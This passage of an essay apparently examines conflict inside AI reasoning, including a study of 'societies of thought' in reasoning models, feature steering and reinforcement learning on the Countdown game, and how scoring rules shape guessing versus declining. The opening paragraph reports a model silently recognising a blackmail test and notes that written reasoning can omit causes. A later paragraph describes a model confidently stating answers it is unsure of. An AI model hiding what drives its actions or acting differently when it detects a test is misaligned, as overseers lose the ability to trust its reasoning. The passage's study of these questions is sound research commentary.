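Evidence from newer models is mixed. Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do, but a reader could predict an action from reasoning that omits some of its causes. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail in a test, the tool that describes internal activity often indicated that the model had recognised the test, even in transcripts where the model never mentioned it. The tool itself relies on a language model, so it may find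 more than is there, but the result is a reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete record.

### Voices that argue

That caution applies to the best-known claim that conflict helps language models think. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) argues that models trained to reason before answering do better partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. The researchers compared the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems with the output of similar models without that training. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in each text: asking and answering questions, shifting to a new perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

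After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. QwQ-32B's was 29 points more likely to contain conflicting perspectives. DeepSeek-R1 used these behaviours more on hard problems, such as graduate-level science questions, and hardly at all on simple logic problems.

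Gemini also judged how many voices each text contained. To check this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't measure how often Gemini would find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind. Such a person might write "Wait, that can't be right" just as a second speaker would.

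The researchers then tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy. They used a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and a method that breaks its internal activity into 32,768 features. One feature was active for expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and all four conversational behaviours increased. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

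This is stronger evidence than counting voices, because the researchers changed something and measured the effect. But they had chosen the feature for its link with changes of perspective. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation, so most of the gain seems to come from something particular to surprise. Surprise may prompt the model to recheck its last step, and checks of the result against the target did increase by almost six per puzzle. But in Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, checking, backtracking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain, so most of it remains unexplained.

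In a third set of experiments, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown with the reward

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

where the format score depends only on marking off the reasoning and the answer correctly. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts of perspective became more common, although the reward took no account of them. By step 120 the model was writing as two characters who called themselves "we", one methodical and one who tried things out.

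Before the main training, the researchers also trained some copies of the model on dialogues about the puzzles and others on ordinary step-by-step solutions. After 40 steps of the main training, the first group solved 38 per cent of the puzzles and the second 28 per cent. With a different small model, the figures at step 150 were 40 and 18 per cent. However, a dialogue may contain more checking than a solution by a single voice. To show that the voices themselves matter, the researchers would need to compare the dialogues with single-voice solutions that contain just as many doubts and corrections.

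Even if the voices do matter, they share a goal. If one voice proposes 30 + 4 − 3 = 31 and the other objects that the target is 32, both lines receive the same reward. Neither voice gains by winning, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates or the modules in Dulberg and colleagues' team. The voices are competing proposals from a system with one measure of success, as in Pandemonium. They are useful because the model can compare attempts before it commits to an answer.

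### What further training removes

Useful arguments within a model may disappear once it no longer needs them. In the Countdown experiment, shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. The reward didn't penalise long reasoning, so the decline probably came from the model's growing skill. Also rewarding short answers would presumably speed up the decline, but it could remove arguments that the hardest problems still require.

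Training removes thrashing only if the reward penalizes it. If the answer key for the triangle listed 24, further training would push both the algebra and the memory toward that answer, and the conflict would end even though the model still remembered an answer. With 48 in the key, more training on the same problem makes the wrong answer more likely. The swings might stop, but only because the memory had become strong enough to determine the answer every time, so a model that no longer thrashes is not necessarily more accurate.

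Training can also add a consideration to a model's thinking. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its verbal space. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement. The training presumably worked by adding principles that compete with whatever had led the model to behave worse.

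The competition between answering and declining persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall, and that it sometimes states an answer confidently when it is unsure. Accuracy and made-up facts can both increase if the newer model declines less. For example, an older model might get 60 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong and decline 30, while a newer one gets 70 right and 12 wrong and declines 18.

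That boundary depends partly on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is better than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. More training under the first rule would weaken the tendency to decline until it rarely competed with the tendency to guess.
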